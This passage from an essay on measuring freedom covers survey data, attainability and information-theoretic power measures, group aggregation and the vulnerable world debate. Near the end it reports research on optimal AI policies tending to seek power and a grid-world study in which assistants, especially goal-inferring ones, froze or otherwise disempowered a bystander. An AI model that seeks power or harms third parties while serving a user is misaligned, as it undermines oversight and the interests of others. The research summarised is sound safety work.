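Ferreira and colleagues then matched each participant to whichever of 23 ranking rules best fitted their answers. When participants judged freedom, 68 per cent followed rules based mainly on size, including 38 per cent who simply counted the options. Only 11 per cent followed rules based on the best option, and 3 per cent followed rules based on possible preferences. After adjusting for differences between the samples, the proportion using size ranged from 57 per cent in Japan and China to 81 per cent in Portugal. When participants judged which plan was better, rules based on quality were more common: 37 per cent 
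followed rules based on the best option and 16 per cent followed rules based on possible preferences, while 16 per cent used size. These answers were less consistent, and on average 30 per cent of a participant's answers contradicted their best-fitting rule.

The results are a problem for the diversity measures, because nearly as many people said that a very similar hospital added freedom as said that a different one did. But two hospitals with similar scores are still separate places, so they differ more than Plan One's service plans do. The survey also bears on the dispute about people with no choice. When each man had one hospital, one scoring 80/80 and the other 60/60, 55 per cent said the men were equally free, as the no-choice axiom requires, but 42 per cent agreed with Sen that the man with the better hospital was freer.

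Ferreira and colleagues also looked for people who value freedom for itself, meaning participants who judged one menu freer and called it the better plan even though they did not think its best hospital was better than the other menu's. Such a case could arise about seven times per person, and 85 per cent of those who faced at least one answered this way at least once. That is weak evidence, since someone who gave this answer by mistake one time in ten would have about an even chance of doing so at least once. Stronger evidence is that 58 per cent did so three times or more, and that 34 per cent at least once preferred a menu whose best hospital they themselves thought was worse. A wish to stay flexible cannot explain all of this, because the pattern also appeared when the extra hospital was worse on both scores. However, participants always answered the question about the better plan last,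 so the earlier questions may have kept freedom on their minds.

A government that published an option count as a measure of freedom would therefore be using the word "freedom" much as most people do, but it could not expect the public to accept the count as proof that one policy is better than another. The survey also cannot show what people think about futures on the scale of AI policy. Its participants judged a stranger's private choice from a complete list of at most three hospitals, each with a trustworthy score, and nobody has such a list for a country in 2050. People who count options when there are three hospitals may not care whether a policy leaves half a million futures or a million, especially when some of those futures are good for them and bad for others.

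### Options nobody wants

It is unclear whether a worthless option, such as the very bad hospital, should count at all. The economists Jones and Sugden would count an option only if a reasonable person in the chooser's situation could prefer it to the alternatives. Pattanaik and Xu later turned this test into a ranking, but Cote points out that the ranking has an absurd result. Suppose a resident has three mediocre services, each of which somebody might reasonably prefer. If the city adds an excellent service that everyone would prefer, the other three fail the test and the count drops from three to one.

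Cote avoids this by judging each option against a standard that does not depend on the rest of the menu. An option is good enough if anyone who had it as an alternative would be answerable for what they did instead. A person who could have taken a free holiday in New Zealand has no excuse for doing something wrong, while a person whose only alternative was a broken arm may have one. Cote then ranks sets by how many good-enough options they contain and uses the total number of options only to break ties. Adding any option therefore raises a set's rank, but no number of bad options makes up for losing a good one. He concludes that a ranking like this measures how valuable a person's freedom is, and that the quality of the options has no bearing on how much freedom the person has. Most of the survey's participants made a similar distinction. For governance, the value of freedom is probably a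 more useful measure than the amount.

Some options make the person who has them worse off. Foster assumes that people choose for themselves and choose correctly, and notes that if a mortal enemy picked from the menu, a longer menu could only do harm. Ordinary mistakes can also make an added option harmful. Suppose a resident has a service worth 10, and the city allows a misleading one worth −20 to her. If she picks the wrong one 5 per cent of the time, her menu is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, down from 10. In the survey, 28 per cent thought that adding the very bad hospital made the insurance plan worse. Ferreira and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment in which more than a quarter of the subjects preferred to have tempting options removed. A count of one person's options should therefore give no credit for an option that people take only by mistake, and arguably should subtract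 something for it.

Each of these corrections gives up some neutrality, because somebody has to decide which options are worthless. Jones and Sugden limit that power by setting aside what the particular resident wants, but an official who applies their test still decides who is reasonable. Judgements of difference may be easier to keep neutral. Cote argues that the distance between two options can be a matter of fact, such as how likely a person is to care which one they get. A city could estimate that with a questionnaire, and officials with different values would get the same number. Residents with unusual needs might still object. If few people care whether a form comes in Welsh, the questionnaire will rate the Welsh and English forms as nearly the same.

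Foster's approach requires someone to judge which preferences people might have and list them. A city can compile the list by asking its residents, but many of the people AI policy will affect are not yet born. MacAskill and Ord want to keep options open because later generations may know better what is worth wanting, which is also a reason to make the list long. The longer the list, the closer the measure comes to a plain count of options, which depends on how finely they are divided. A short list avoids this problem, but whoever writes it has to decide now what later generations could reasonably want.

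## Which options a person can actually reach

A list of residents' possible preferences is of little use until the city knows what happens when someone acts on one. The city's brochure may offer home visits, but a resident who wants one may wait on hold for an hour and give up. A count of the options in the brochure would still include home visits.

One way to correct the count is to weight each option by its attainability, the probability that a person who wanted it would bring it about. Cote proposes adding up these probabilities instead of counting each option as one. In a case he borrows from the philosopher Garnett, someone wakes in a room with a combination lock on the door and doesn't know the combination. If the lock has three digits and there is time for one guess, leaving has an attainability of 0.001, which rises to 0.01 if the person learns the first digit.

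The words "who wanted it" distinguish attainability from Carter's measure, which also uses probabilities, but of other people blocking an option whatever the person intends. Cote imagines an enemy who reads minds and blocks only what the victim sets out to do. Carter's measure rates the victim almost as free as anyone else, because at any moment the enemy leaves most options alone. But every option has low attainability, because the enemy would step in as soon as the victim wanted it. A benefits office that audited everyone who appealed, and nobody else, would have a similar effect.

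Obstacles can also lie within the person. In Côté's example, Willy and Regina can each spend the evening on one of three kinds of work or go out drinking. Both have resolved to work, but Regina keeps her resolutions and Willy hardly ever does. If Willy has a 0.2 chance of carrying out each kind of work, he scores 1.6 and Regina scores 4. A commentary on this example, *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020), points out that attainability must therefore depend on the person as well as the option, and that a lack of money can lower it as easily as a lack of willpower.

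Attainability can also rise when the list of options stays the same. Under the Save More Tomorrow scheme, employees decided before a pay rise whether to put it into their pensions. In the first company to use it, savings rates rose from 3.5 to 11.6 per cent. Cote argues that the scheme increased people's freedom because it made saving easier without making spending harder.

A city can estimate such probabilities by watching what happens to people who try. For futures that have not happened yet, it needs a world model, which describes the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, and the likely consequences of those actions. Computer scientists have developed several numerical measures that can be calculated from a world model, mostly to guide AI systems.

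### Measures for a perfect chooser

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a way to penalise an AI system that closes off possibilities while it carries out a task. They define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and "max" means that the agent follows the best possible strategy. The discount factor γ makes distant states count for less. If γ is 0.9, a state that is certainly one step away has a reachability of 0.9, one that is three steps away has 0.73, and one that the agent can never reach has 0. If γ is 1, delay makes no difference and R is simply the best achievable chance of ever getting there.

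Relative reachability compares the state after an action with a baseline, such as the state that would have followed if the system had done nothing. It is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the model:

(1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in a simulated grid where an agent had to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where it would be stuck, while a slightly longer route left it movable. The agent could never restore the exact starting position on either route, so a penalty based only on whether it could do so was the same for both, and the agent took the shorter one. With a penalty based on relative reachability, it took the longer route, because a box stuck in the corner puts many more states out of reach.

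This formula counts only losses, so it measures the damage a change does and does not rank plans. Suppose the model contains only the city's eleven services, with γ at 1. Moving from Plan Two to Plan One loses three of the eleven, a score of 0.27, and moving from Plan One to Plan Two loses eight, a score of 0.73. Comparing the total number of reachable states instead would hide some losses. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt and replaces it with a vase, and the vase breaks at the end of the belt. The total could stay the same even though the vase is broken.

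The exact calculation needs the reachability of every state from every other, which Krakovna and colleagues say is not feasible beyond simple grids. The earlier twenty-question model of a country has about a million states, or about a trillion pairs. The measure also gives every state equal weight and ignores everything a person must give up to reach a state except time. Under this measure, an appeal that a resident can win next month only by giving up her job is as reachable as one she can win next month while keeping it.

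Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, consider how well an agent could do at many different goals. They give every state a random reward, work out the best the agent could achieve, and average the result over many such assignments:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward of the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and V*(s) is the total discounted reward from the best strategy. The fraction in front converts that total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can choose which of two states to settle in has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With three states, its POWER is 3/4.

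This is Arrow's average again, with random tastes in place of estimated ones, and it can account for duplicates. If the rewards of all the services are independent, Plan One scores 8/9 and Plan Two 3/4. But if Plan One's eight services always have the same reward, because nobody cares about the screen design, Plan One scores 1/2. The score therefore depends on the distribution of rewards. If an agent is rewarded only for being shut down, it has the most POWER after somebody shuts it down. Turner and colleagues prove a weaker result that doesn't require choosing a distribution. If everything an agent can do from state A has a counterpart in state B, then B has at least as much POWER as A in at least half of the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states.

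A third measure, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed in 2005, uses neither goals nor rewards. It treats the world as a communication channel, with the agent's actions going in at one end and the readings of its sensors coming out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel in bits, meaning the most that the later readings could reveal about the earlier actions:

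max over p(a) of Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a)/p(s)].

In this formula, p(a) is how often the agent takes action a, p(s|a) is the chance that a leads to reading s, and p(s) is how often s occurs overall. The maximum is only a step in the calculation. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, explains that an agent that seeks empowerment does not have to choose its actions in the proportions that produce this maximum.

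If every action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, a standard result that *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) restates. Plan One then has 3 bits and Plan Two has 1.58. Uncertainty lowers empowerment. Suppose a resident has two buttons, and each has its labelled effect 90 per cent of the time and the other button's effect the rest of the time. Empowerment is then 0.53 bits, equivalent to about 1.4 reliable options. If the buttons work only half the time, empowerment is zero, because the choice of button makes no difference.

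But if both buttons always do the opposite of what their labels say, empowerment rises to one bit. A resident who knew about the fault could get what she wanted by pressing the other button, but one who trusted the labels never would. All three measures assume a person who chooses perfectly. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery. There is a strategy under which a player buys the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that the player has the power to win.

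### From attainability to an effective number

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) starts from a model's predictions of how people would act. A goal is any set of states that a person might want, such as all states in which an official has reconsidered that person's claim. The goal's attainability, C, is 1 if the goal is already met. Otherwise, C is γ times the average attainability at the next step, given how the person would act if they had that goal and how everyone else is likely to act.

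A measure of a person's power, I, has to combine the attainabilities of all her possible goals into one number. Heitzig and Potham set out seven axioms that together leave only one type of formula.

Three of the axioms determine its general shape. Only the attainabilities matter, not which goal has which. Raising any of them raises power, without sudden jumps. And if a goal is equally attainable in two situations, it makes no difference to which of them offers more power. By a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, power must then be a sum, possibly rescaled:

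I = F(f(C₁) + f(C₂) + …).

Under a fourth axiom, adding an unreachable goal changes nothing, so f(0) = 0, and F and f are the same for any number of goals.

The fifth axiom is a preference for reliability. If two goals have attainabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, changing them to 0.3 and 0.7 increases power. So f(0.3) + f(0.7) must be greater than f(0.4) + f(0.6), which means f gets steeper as C rises. Under the sixth axiom, multiplying every attainability in two situations by the same factor, as an equal delay would, never changes which situation has more power. Only positive powers, logarithms and negative powers have this property, and of these only positive powers are defined at zero. That leaves f(C) = αC^ζ, where ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1 to satisfy the fifth axiom.

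The last axiom determines F. If someone's life divides into two unrelated parts, her power overall should be the sum of her power in each. Write X for the sum of C^ζ over the goals in one part and Y for the same sum in the other. The chance of achieving a goal from each part is the product of their attainabilities, so the sum over all such pairs is XY. F must therefore turn multiplication into addition, as logarithms do. Measured in bits, the result is

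I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …).

The sum in brackets is the effective number of attainable goals. If someone can achieve any of k goals with certainty, that number is k and their power is log₂ k bits.

The final step of the proof is exact only without discounting. If γ is 0.9 and two unrelated goals are both certain to come true next year, each has an attainability of 0.9. Achieving both also has an attainability of 0.9, because they come true in the same year, but multiplying the two attainabilities, as the proof does, gives 0.81. The independence axiom is a more serious problem. It fails here for the same reason as it did with the red and blue cars, so the formula counts eight goals that differ only in screen design as eight separate goals.

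Heitzig and Potham recognise that the list of goals can distort the result, because some goals come in many more variations than others. In an appendix they suggest treating every state in the world model as a goal, so that nobody has to write a list, but the number of goals then depends on how finely the model divides states. They had argued against much the same idea in an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), partly because single-state goals cause problems when somebody refines the model.

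The measure is closely related to empowerment. For a one-off choice by a perfectly rational person, with each outcome as a goal and ζ at 1, Heitzig and Potham prove that I is never lower than empowerment. With buttons that work 90 per cent of the time, I is log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits and empowerment is 0.53 bits. The two are equal if every action has a certain and distinct result. When ζ is above 1, I is never lower than a version of empowerment that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty about what each action will do. These results no longer hold once people make mistakes, because mistakes reduce I but don't affect empowerment. If each button always does the opposite of its label and a resident trusts the labels, both her goals have an attainability of zero.

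### Eight options at 0.5 or three at 0.9

Suppose a resident who wants a particular service plan under Plan One has a 0.5 chance of getting it, while one who wants a particular supplier under Plan Two has a 0.9 chance. With ζ at 2, Plan One has an effective number of 8 × 0.5² = 2, or 1 bit. Plan Two has 3 × 0.9² = 2.43, or 1.28 bits. This reverses the ranking from the plain count, in which Plan One led by eight to three.

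The reversal depends on ζ as well as on the probabilities. Cote's sum corresponds to a ζ of 1 and keeps Plan One ahead by 4 to 2.7. The plans score equally when ζ is about 1.67, but the axioms only require ζ to be above 1.

Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 on grounds of symmetry. Someone who can bring about any of k outcomes for certain has log₂ k bits. Someone for whom chance picks one of the k, whatever they do, has (1 − ζ) log₂ k bits, which is the negative of the first value only if ζ is 2. At that setting, a person with three outcomes left to chance has −1.58 bits, while a person whose fate is already fixed has zero. Neither can affect anything, so it is not obvious that either has more power. The symmetry is convenient but is little guide to how much reliability matters to residents, so a city using this measure should report the values of ζ at which its preferred plan no longer ranks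 first.

### Mistakes and the length of the menu

People often pick the wrong thing even when nothing stands in their way. In Heitzig and Potham's simplest example, a person wants one of k options and chooses it with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

The number β (beta) represents skill. At zero the person picks at random, and when it is large they almost always get what they wanted. The effective number of attainable goals is k times this probability to the power ζ. A longer menu contains more goals but makes each of them less likely, and the best length works out at

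k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

If β and ζ are both 2, this is 6.4, so the best menu has about six options. The effective number is 1.86 with three options, 2.13 with six, 2.11 with eight and 1.57 with twenty. With a hundred it falls to 0.48, which is worse than having only one option. Empowerment, by contrast, would keep rising as the menu grew.

On these figures, the city's eight plans would not be too many. A resident with a β of 2 would get the one she wanted 51 per cent of the time under Plan One and 79 per cent under Plan Two, but Plan One would still score higher, at 2.11 to 1.86. The number of options therefore cannot explain Plan Two's lead in the earlier calculation, where the chance of success was 0.9. Plan Two's services would have to be easier to get for some other reason, perhaps because three distinct suppliers are easier to tell apart than eight near-copies.

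The formula can't represent that difference because it treats every wrong option as equally tempting. It also counts every mistake as a complete failure, so a resident who wanted 200 messages a month and got 250 scores the same as one who got nothing. Broader goals, such as "a plan with at least 200 messages", would partly solve this.

The best menu length rises from about two options when β is 1 to nineteen when it is 3. Before shortening a menu on this basis, officials would need to measure how often residents make mistakes in this kind of choice, and some groups probably make many more mistakes than others.

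They would also need to check what a behaviour model was designed for. The model in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version includes habits and people's beliefs about one another. It also assumes that people expect an AI system to do the worst thing its promises allow. They say they chose this assumption to encourage the system to make promises, not because it is realistic. That may be reasonable in an AI system's objective, but a city that wants to know what its residents can do should use a model that fits their behaviour.

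### How far ahead to look

The horizon of a measure is how many steps ahead it counts. Of the city's two plans, Plan One offers more options at the first choice, but by the second Plan Two leads by 9 possible sequences to 8, and by the fourth it leads by 81 to 8. N actions per step give N^n sequences over n steps, as *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) notes, so a small change in the horizon can greatly change the count.

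Empowerment counts the distinct states a person can reach at the horizon, not the sequences of choices that lead to them. Plan Two therefore leads to three states if the model records only which supplier a resident has in the final year, and to 81 only if it also records her earlier suppliers. Turner and colleagues describe two worlds with equal empowerment at every horizon, although in one of them the agent has more control over what happens along the way. In another of their examples, empowerment alternates between two values depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it doesn't converge as the horizon gets longer.

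In the usual multi-step version, the agent also commits to its whole sequence of actions at the start. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) adopts this rule because it greatly simplifies the calculation. But the rule leaves out the main benefit of letting residents choose every five years, which is that they can learn what suits them and then switch.

The comparison is less fragile when it measures attainability. Suppose each possible twenty-year sequence is a goal, the choices are independent, and ζ is 2. Plan Two then has an effective number of 2.43⁴ = 34.9, or 5.1 bits, while Plan One, with a single choice, has 1 bit. If Plan One's residents could also choose again every five years, its effective number would be 2⁴ = 16, or 4 bits. Adding that contract clause put Plan One ahead by 4,096 to 81 in a plain count, but here Plan Two stays ahead because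 it has the higher effective number at every choice.

Discounting replaces a sharp cut-off with a gradual decline. At a discount of 5 per cent a year, a goal that a resident is certain to achieve in fifteen years has an attainability of 0.46. With ζ at 2, it adds only 0.46² = 0.21 to her effective number. Squaring the attainability also squares the discount factor, so a discount of 5 per cent a year has the effect of nearly 10 per cent. Anyone who chooses a high ζ because they value reliability will therefore also give less weight to the distant future, perhaps without meaning to. Even at 1 per cent a year, a goal that a twenty-year-old is certain to achieve at seventy adds only 0.37. This is a serious drawback for anyone worried about decisions whose effects last for generations.

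### Options that depend on someone's goodwill

Cote describes an enslaved person whose kind master never interferes. This person may be as likely as a free person to succeed at whatever they try, so every measure based on attainability could score the two equally. Yet the master could stop the enslaved person at any time by changing his mind.

To capture this, Cote proposes a separate measure of robustness, which grades each option by how different the world would have to be for the person to lose it. The grade is 0 if the option is already unavailable and 1 if it remains available in every possible world within some agreed distance of ours. He bases the distances on the philosopher David Lewis's account of similarity between possible worlds. The enslaved person's options get low grades because very little would have to change for that person to lose them, even if the change is unlikely.

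Carter and the philosopher Shnayderman object that there is always a nearby, if improbable, world in which somebody kills you, which would make all your options equally fragile. Cote replies that the grade could depend on how large a range of nearby worlds preserves the option, or that it could consider only worlds in which someone takes the option away arbitrarily. He admits that similarity between worlds is vague, so the measure often does not determine which of two people is freer. He also admits that it breaks the rule that people with only one option are equally free, and that it can give Willy and Regina the same score because it ignores how likely each is to succeed. Cote concludes that neither measure can replace the other.

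The difference matters when people depend on one AI system. Suppose a resident can reach five services with a probability of 0.9 each, but four of them only through a particular company's assistant. With ζ at 2, her effective number is 5 × 0.9² = 4.05. A 2 per cent chance that the company withdraws the assistant lowers this only to 3.92, but an actual withdrawal would leave her with 0.81. Heitzig and Potham suggest building into the world model a chance that the AI system stops working or becomes corrupted. This helps with breakdowns, but it treats the company's freedom to withdraw as a probability, which may be tiny as long as the company is friendly. The city could instead publish both 4.05 and 0.81, which would show how much depends on the company's goodwill without requiring a theory of possible worlds.

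### Options people have never heard of

Suppose the city gives residents the right to have a human official review any decision, but hardly tells anyone. If the world model includes this right, relative reachability, POWER and empowerment all count it in full, because they assume people follow the best possible strategy.

Turner and colleagues suggest replacing that strategy with the best one the agent knows. In their example, an agent goes left or right and then acts again. Going left leads to two outcomes, both easy to find. Going right leads to three, but two require one particular action each, out of an astronomically large number. For most rewards, ordinary POWER is higher on the right, but an agent that doesn't know the two special actions can do more on the left. If rewards are again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 at the start,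 one that knows how to reach three of the five outcomes has 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five has 5/6. Like the woman who learned to read at forty, the agent gains power by learning, though nothing else in the world has changed.

*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes empowerment as a measure of the options that are "available and visible" to an organism. An option is visible in this sense if the organism's sensors register the result, even if the organism doesn't know about the action. If a resident's complaint changes how the office treats other people and she never finds out, the change adds nothing to her empowerment. The right to a review would add to it even if she had never heard of that right, as long as she would notice the outcome.

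Heitzig and Potham's measure can reflect people's ignorance of their options, because it depends on what they would actually do. Someone who has never heard of the review will not ask for it, so its attainability for that person is close to zero. But the behaviour model has to include what people know. A model based only on the records of residents who asked for reviews would make the right to a review look far more attainable than it is. None of the measures counts options missing from the world model, including those that nobody has invented yet.

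Measuring the options of an average resident is also risky. Suppose one resident in ten knows about the review and is sure to get it if she wants it, and the others have no chance. The average attainability is 0.1, which with ζ at 2 adds 0.01 to the average resident's effective number. If the city calculates each resident's number separately, the review adds 1 for one resident in ten and nothing for the rest, an average of 0.1. Using an average resident therefore understates the review's contribution by a factor of ten and hides that nine residents in ten get nothing from it.

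## Adding up options across people and generations

If a city adds up each resident's effective number of options, it can count the same thing twice. Suppose the city has one caseworker appointment left this week and either of two residents could book it. Both have the option of seeing a caseworker, so the sum includes two appointments when only one exists.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room. Any of them can pick up a key and leave, but the door then shuts for good on the other nine. Nobody leaves, so each person remains free to go, and adding up their freedoms gives the same total as for a room that all ten could leave one after another. In *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, Schmidt (2020) treats the comparison as a challenge to the usual view that a society's freedom is the total of its members' freedoms.

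### Options that people cannot all use

One response is to count an option only if everyone could use it at once. The philosopher John Gray objected that a telephone network cannot carry calls from all its subscribers at the same time, yet nobody thinks this makes them unfree. This rule would also exclude hospital beds and most roads.

Attainability handles both cases better because it depends on what other people are likely to do. Heitzig and Potham average other people's behaviour over all the goals they might have, so the fact that Cohen's prisoners happen to stay put doesn't affect the result. If each of the other nine has an even chance of going for the door, and they reach it in random order, a prisoner who wants to leave succeeds about 20 per cent of the time. If a thousand subscribers share a hundred lines and each is on the phone 5 per cent of the time, a caller almost always gets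 through. But if we assumed that half the subscribers wanted to be on the phone at once, a caller would get a line only about one time in five. The model therefore has to specify how common each goal is as well as what the goals are.

Schmidt's own solution is that the prisoners are less free because each has the power to lock the other nine in, whether or not anyone uses it. Telephone subscribers have no such power over one another. Cote's kind slave master raises the same concern, and a probability captures it only if there is a real chance that somebody will leave.

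Schmidt would still calculate a society's freedom from that of individuals, partly because anyone who adds the freedom of groups must decide which groups count. A person may belong to a social class, a church and the set of people who share her surname. Heitzig and Potham mention the alternative of measuring every group's power to achieve collective goals, but even twenty people form more than a million groups.

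What other people do also depends on the rules. Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, defines a person's "equilibrium menu" as the outcomes she can achieve given how everyone else behaves. In one example, several people share a bicycle, and it is missing a third of the time, so a trip has an attainability of 2/3. The chance that someone else wants to ride it at that moment is only 1/6, but people who think they may need it soon keep it in their rooms. A booking system that stopped the hoarding could raise the attainability of a trip to 5/6 without a second bicycle. It would work by changing what people expect of one another, and an AI system could also change those expectations dishonestly.

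### Options that change other people's options

The economist Prasanta Pattanaik showed in 1994 that opportunity sets are no longer clearly defined once people interact, even in a simple exchange economy, as Rommeswinkel recounts in *Measuring Freedom in Games* (2021). *Individual Freedom of Choice in a Social Setting* (Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy, 1996) examines how to rank individual opportunity sets when other people are present.

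Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, argues for ranking descriptions of what each person can do and what results from every combination of their choices. Suppose someone walks in a forest and a new law lets the neighbours hunt there. They can still do so, but may now get shot. Or suppose a country that has allowed only traditional medicine lets its doctors practise modern medicine too. Patients gain, although the law gives new options only to doctors.

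Bervoets derives two rules for ranking situations from axioms. Max ranks them by the best outcome a person could get if everyone else chose as that person would like. MaxMin ranks them by the best outcome the person can guarantee whatever the others do. For a non-smoking diner who likes to see others enjoy a cigarette but cannot bear heavy smoke, a restaurant's new smoking area is an improvement under Max but makes things worse under MaxMin.

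Bervoets considers both rules too crude. Under Max, giving other people more options can never reduce a person's freedom, and under MaxMin it can never increase that freedom. Each rule is also based on a single outcome, so neither covers people who change which actions someone else can take later, such as a driver who injures a pedestrian or a surgeon who enables a patient to walk again. A world model with several steps can represent such cases.

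Rommeswinkel measures how much people's choices influence what happens to them, in bits, and adds the results across people. The measure depends on how people actually behave. In the early 1950s, bus drivers in Montgomery, Alabama, often made Black passengers stand for white ones, although no passenger legally had to give up a seat to another. The few who refused risked arrest, so a list of legal options would overstate Black passengers' freedom.

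The drawback of Rommeswinkel's measure is that an option nobody uses adds nothing to it. Sher gives the example of Ann, who is so loyal that she would never criticise the government. If nobody in her position ever did, abolishing the right to criticise would not lower the measure, but most people would call it a loss of freedom.

### Options that destroy options

Some options mainly take away other people's options. Sher quotes Jeremy Bentham on a man whose neighbour has tied him to a tree. A legislator must restrict the neighbour's liberty to protect the victim's. If we count only the neighbour's option to tie and the victim's option to walk away, the two cancel out, so a plain count supports a law against this only if it includes everything the victim could do when untied.

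The extreme case is a technology that lets almost anyone destroy everyone's options. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless policing and global governance become much stronger. In one version, "easy nukes", a technology is both very destructive and easy to use. The Effective Altruism Forum page *civilizational vulnerabilities* quotes Bostrom's definition of the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

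Suppose a town has 1,000 residents with 100 options each, and every resident receives a device that can kill everyone. A plain count of options rises from 100,000 to 101,000. If each resident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using the device, the chance that nobody does is only 37 per cent, and a count weighted by attainability falls below 38,000, correctly showing a loss. But if each resident's chance of using the device is 1 in a million, the weighted count rises to about 100,900, because a thousand new options to kill everyone outweigh a 0.1 per cent risk that someone will. To exclude those options, the town would have to judge separately that they have no value.

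Bostrom argues that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against many such vulnerabilities, and that this argument strengthens roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true. A commenter on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of Bostrom, points out that his claim is narrower than critics suppose. In the passage at issue, Bostrom says mass surveillance is necessary only if a single malicious use of some biotechnology could cause a pandemic that kills billions.

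*Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with bombs, germs or computer hacking. It also warns that policy based on very unlikely extreme cases may turn out badly, as lawyers say of laws written for unusual cases. The lack of a trend does not rule out a single discovery that changes everything at once. The second point is stronger, because surveillance would definitely make everyone's options depend on the goodwill of whoever runs it, and a government that cannot estimate how likely the hypothesis is to be true cannot say whether surveillance is worth that dependence.

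### Weighting people who have little

Even with a reliable number for each person, the city has to decide whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Heitzig and Potham combine the individual scores into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where I is a person's power in bits, the sum covers everyone, and ξ (xi) determines how much extra weight goes to people with little power. If ξ is 1, each person adds 1 divided by their effective number of attainable goals. Someone with one goal adds 1 to the sum, someone with two adds 0.5, and someone with a hundred adds 0.01. The smaller the sum, the higher P.

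Suppose one person has 3 bits (eight goals) and another has 0 bits (one goal). Their sum is 1/8 + 1 = 1.125, so P is −0.17. Two people with 1 bit (two goals) each have a sum of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so P is 0. The equal pair therefore ranks higher, although the unequal pair has more bits in total (3 against 2) and more goals (9 against 4). If ξ is below about 0.69, the unequal pair ranks higher instead.

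Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from nine axioms. The first four apply the same conditions to people that individual power had to meet for goals, so it makes no difference who has which score. The fifth requires that adding an all-powerful person leave the total unchanged, so each person's contribution must shrink towards zero as their power grows, which rules out a plain sum of bits.

As before, an equal delay to everyone's goals must not change how two situations rank. Each person loses the same number of bits from such a delay, so this requirement and the other axioms together lead to the exponential form. Heitzig and Potham also require one of two further conditions. Either moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P, or some losses are so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. The logarithm again comes from requiring that one person's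 power over unrelated parts of life add up.

The condition about moving power is stronger than it sounds, because it applies to power measured in bits. Moving one bit from the person with 3 to the person with 0 leaves them with 2 and 1. P goes up, even though the stronger person loses four goals (from eight to four) and the weaker one gains only one (from one to two).

A corollary shows how far the formula protects a person's last bit of choice. Suppose one person drops from 1 bit to 0, and k others start with 1 bit each. If k is no more than 2^ξ − 1, no increase in the others' power can make up for the loss. When ξ is 1, this protection holds against only one other person. If two others each went from two goals to five, their combined gain would outweigh the loss. Protecting one person's last bit against gains by a million others would require a ξ of about 20.

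Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. The objection that it is too extreme is strongest for people who already have many options. Even if ξ is 1, raising someone from a thousand goals to a million improves P less than raising someone else from 2 goals to 2.01. A city that mainly wants to protect a minimum could do so more simply, by rejecting any plan that leaves a resident without a choice and comparing the remaining plans with less aversion to inequality.

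### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI assistant that serves one person may give no weight to anyone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied how this affects a bystander. They measured empowerment by how much a person's next three moves reveal about the state that follows, based on the actions people actually take. An assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over time, with later steps discounted, is lower than it would be with a reference assistant, which in the experiments acted at random.

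Yang and colleagues also proved a theorem about when this happens. Suppose an assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander more often than the reference assistant does. If the resulting losses exceed the bystander's gains from the assistant's other actions, the bystander ends up with less empowerment. The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, but it shows that the outcome depends on how often the assistant takes such actions, not just on whether they are available.

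The experiments took place in simulated five-by-five grids containing walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walked towards a goal, and whenever one of them reached their goal, a new one appeared elsewhere. Some assistants learned to maximise the user's empowerment, while others inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. Yang and colleagues generated 100 random layouts for each of four levels of ability. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

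| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant that was equally likely to help or harm the bystander would have a rate of 50 per cent. The first two rows are therefore weak evidence of a general tendency to harm. The last row is much more informative, because the two assistants had the same abilities and differed only in their objective. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant that inferred the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The other assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason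 to freeze the bystander.

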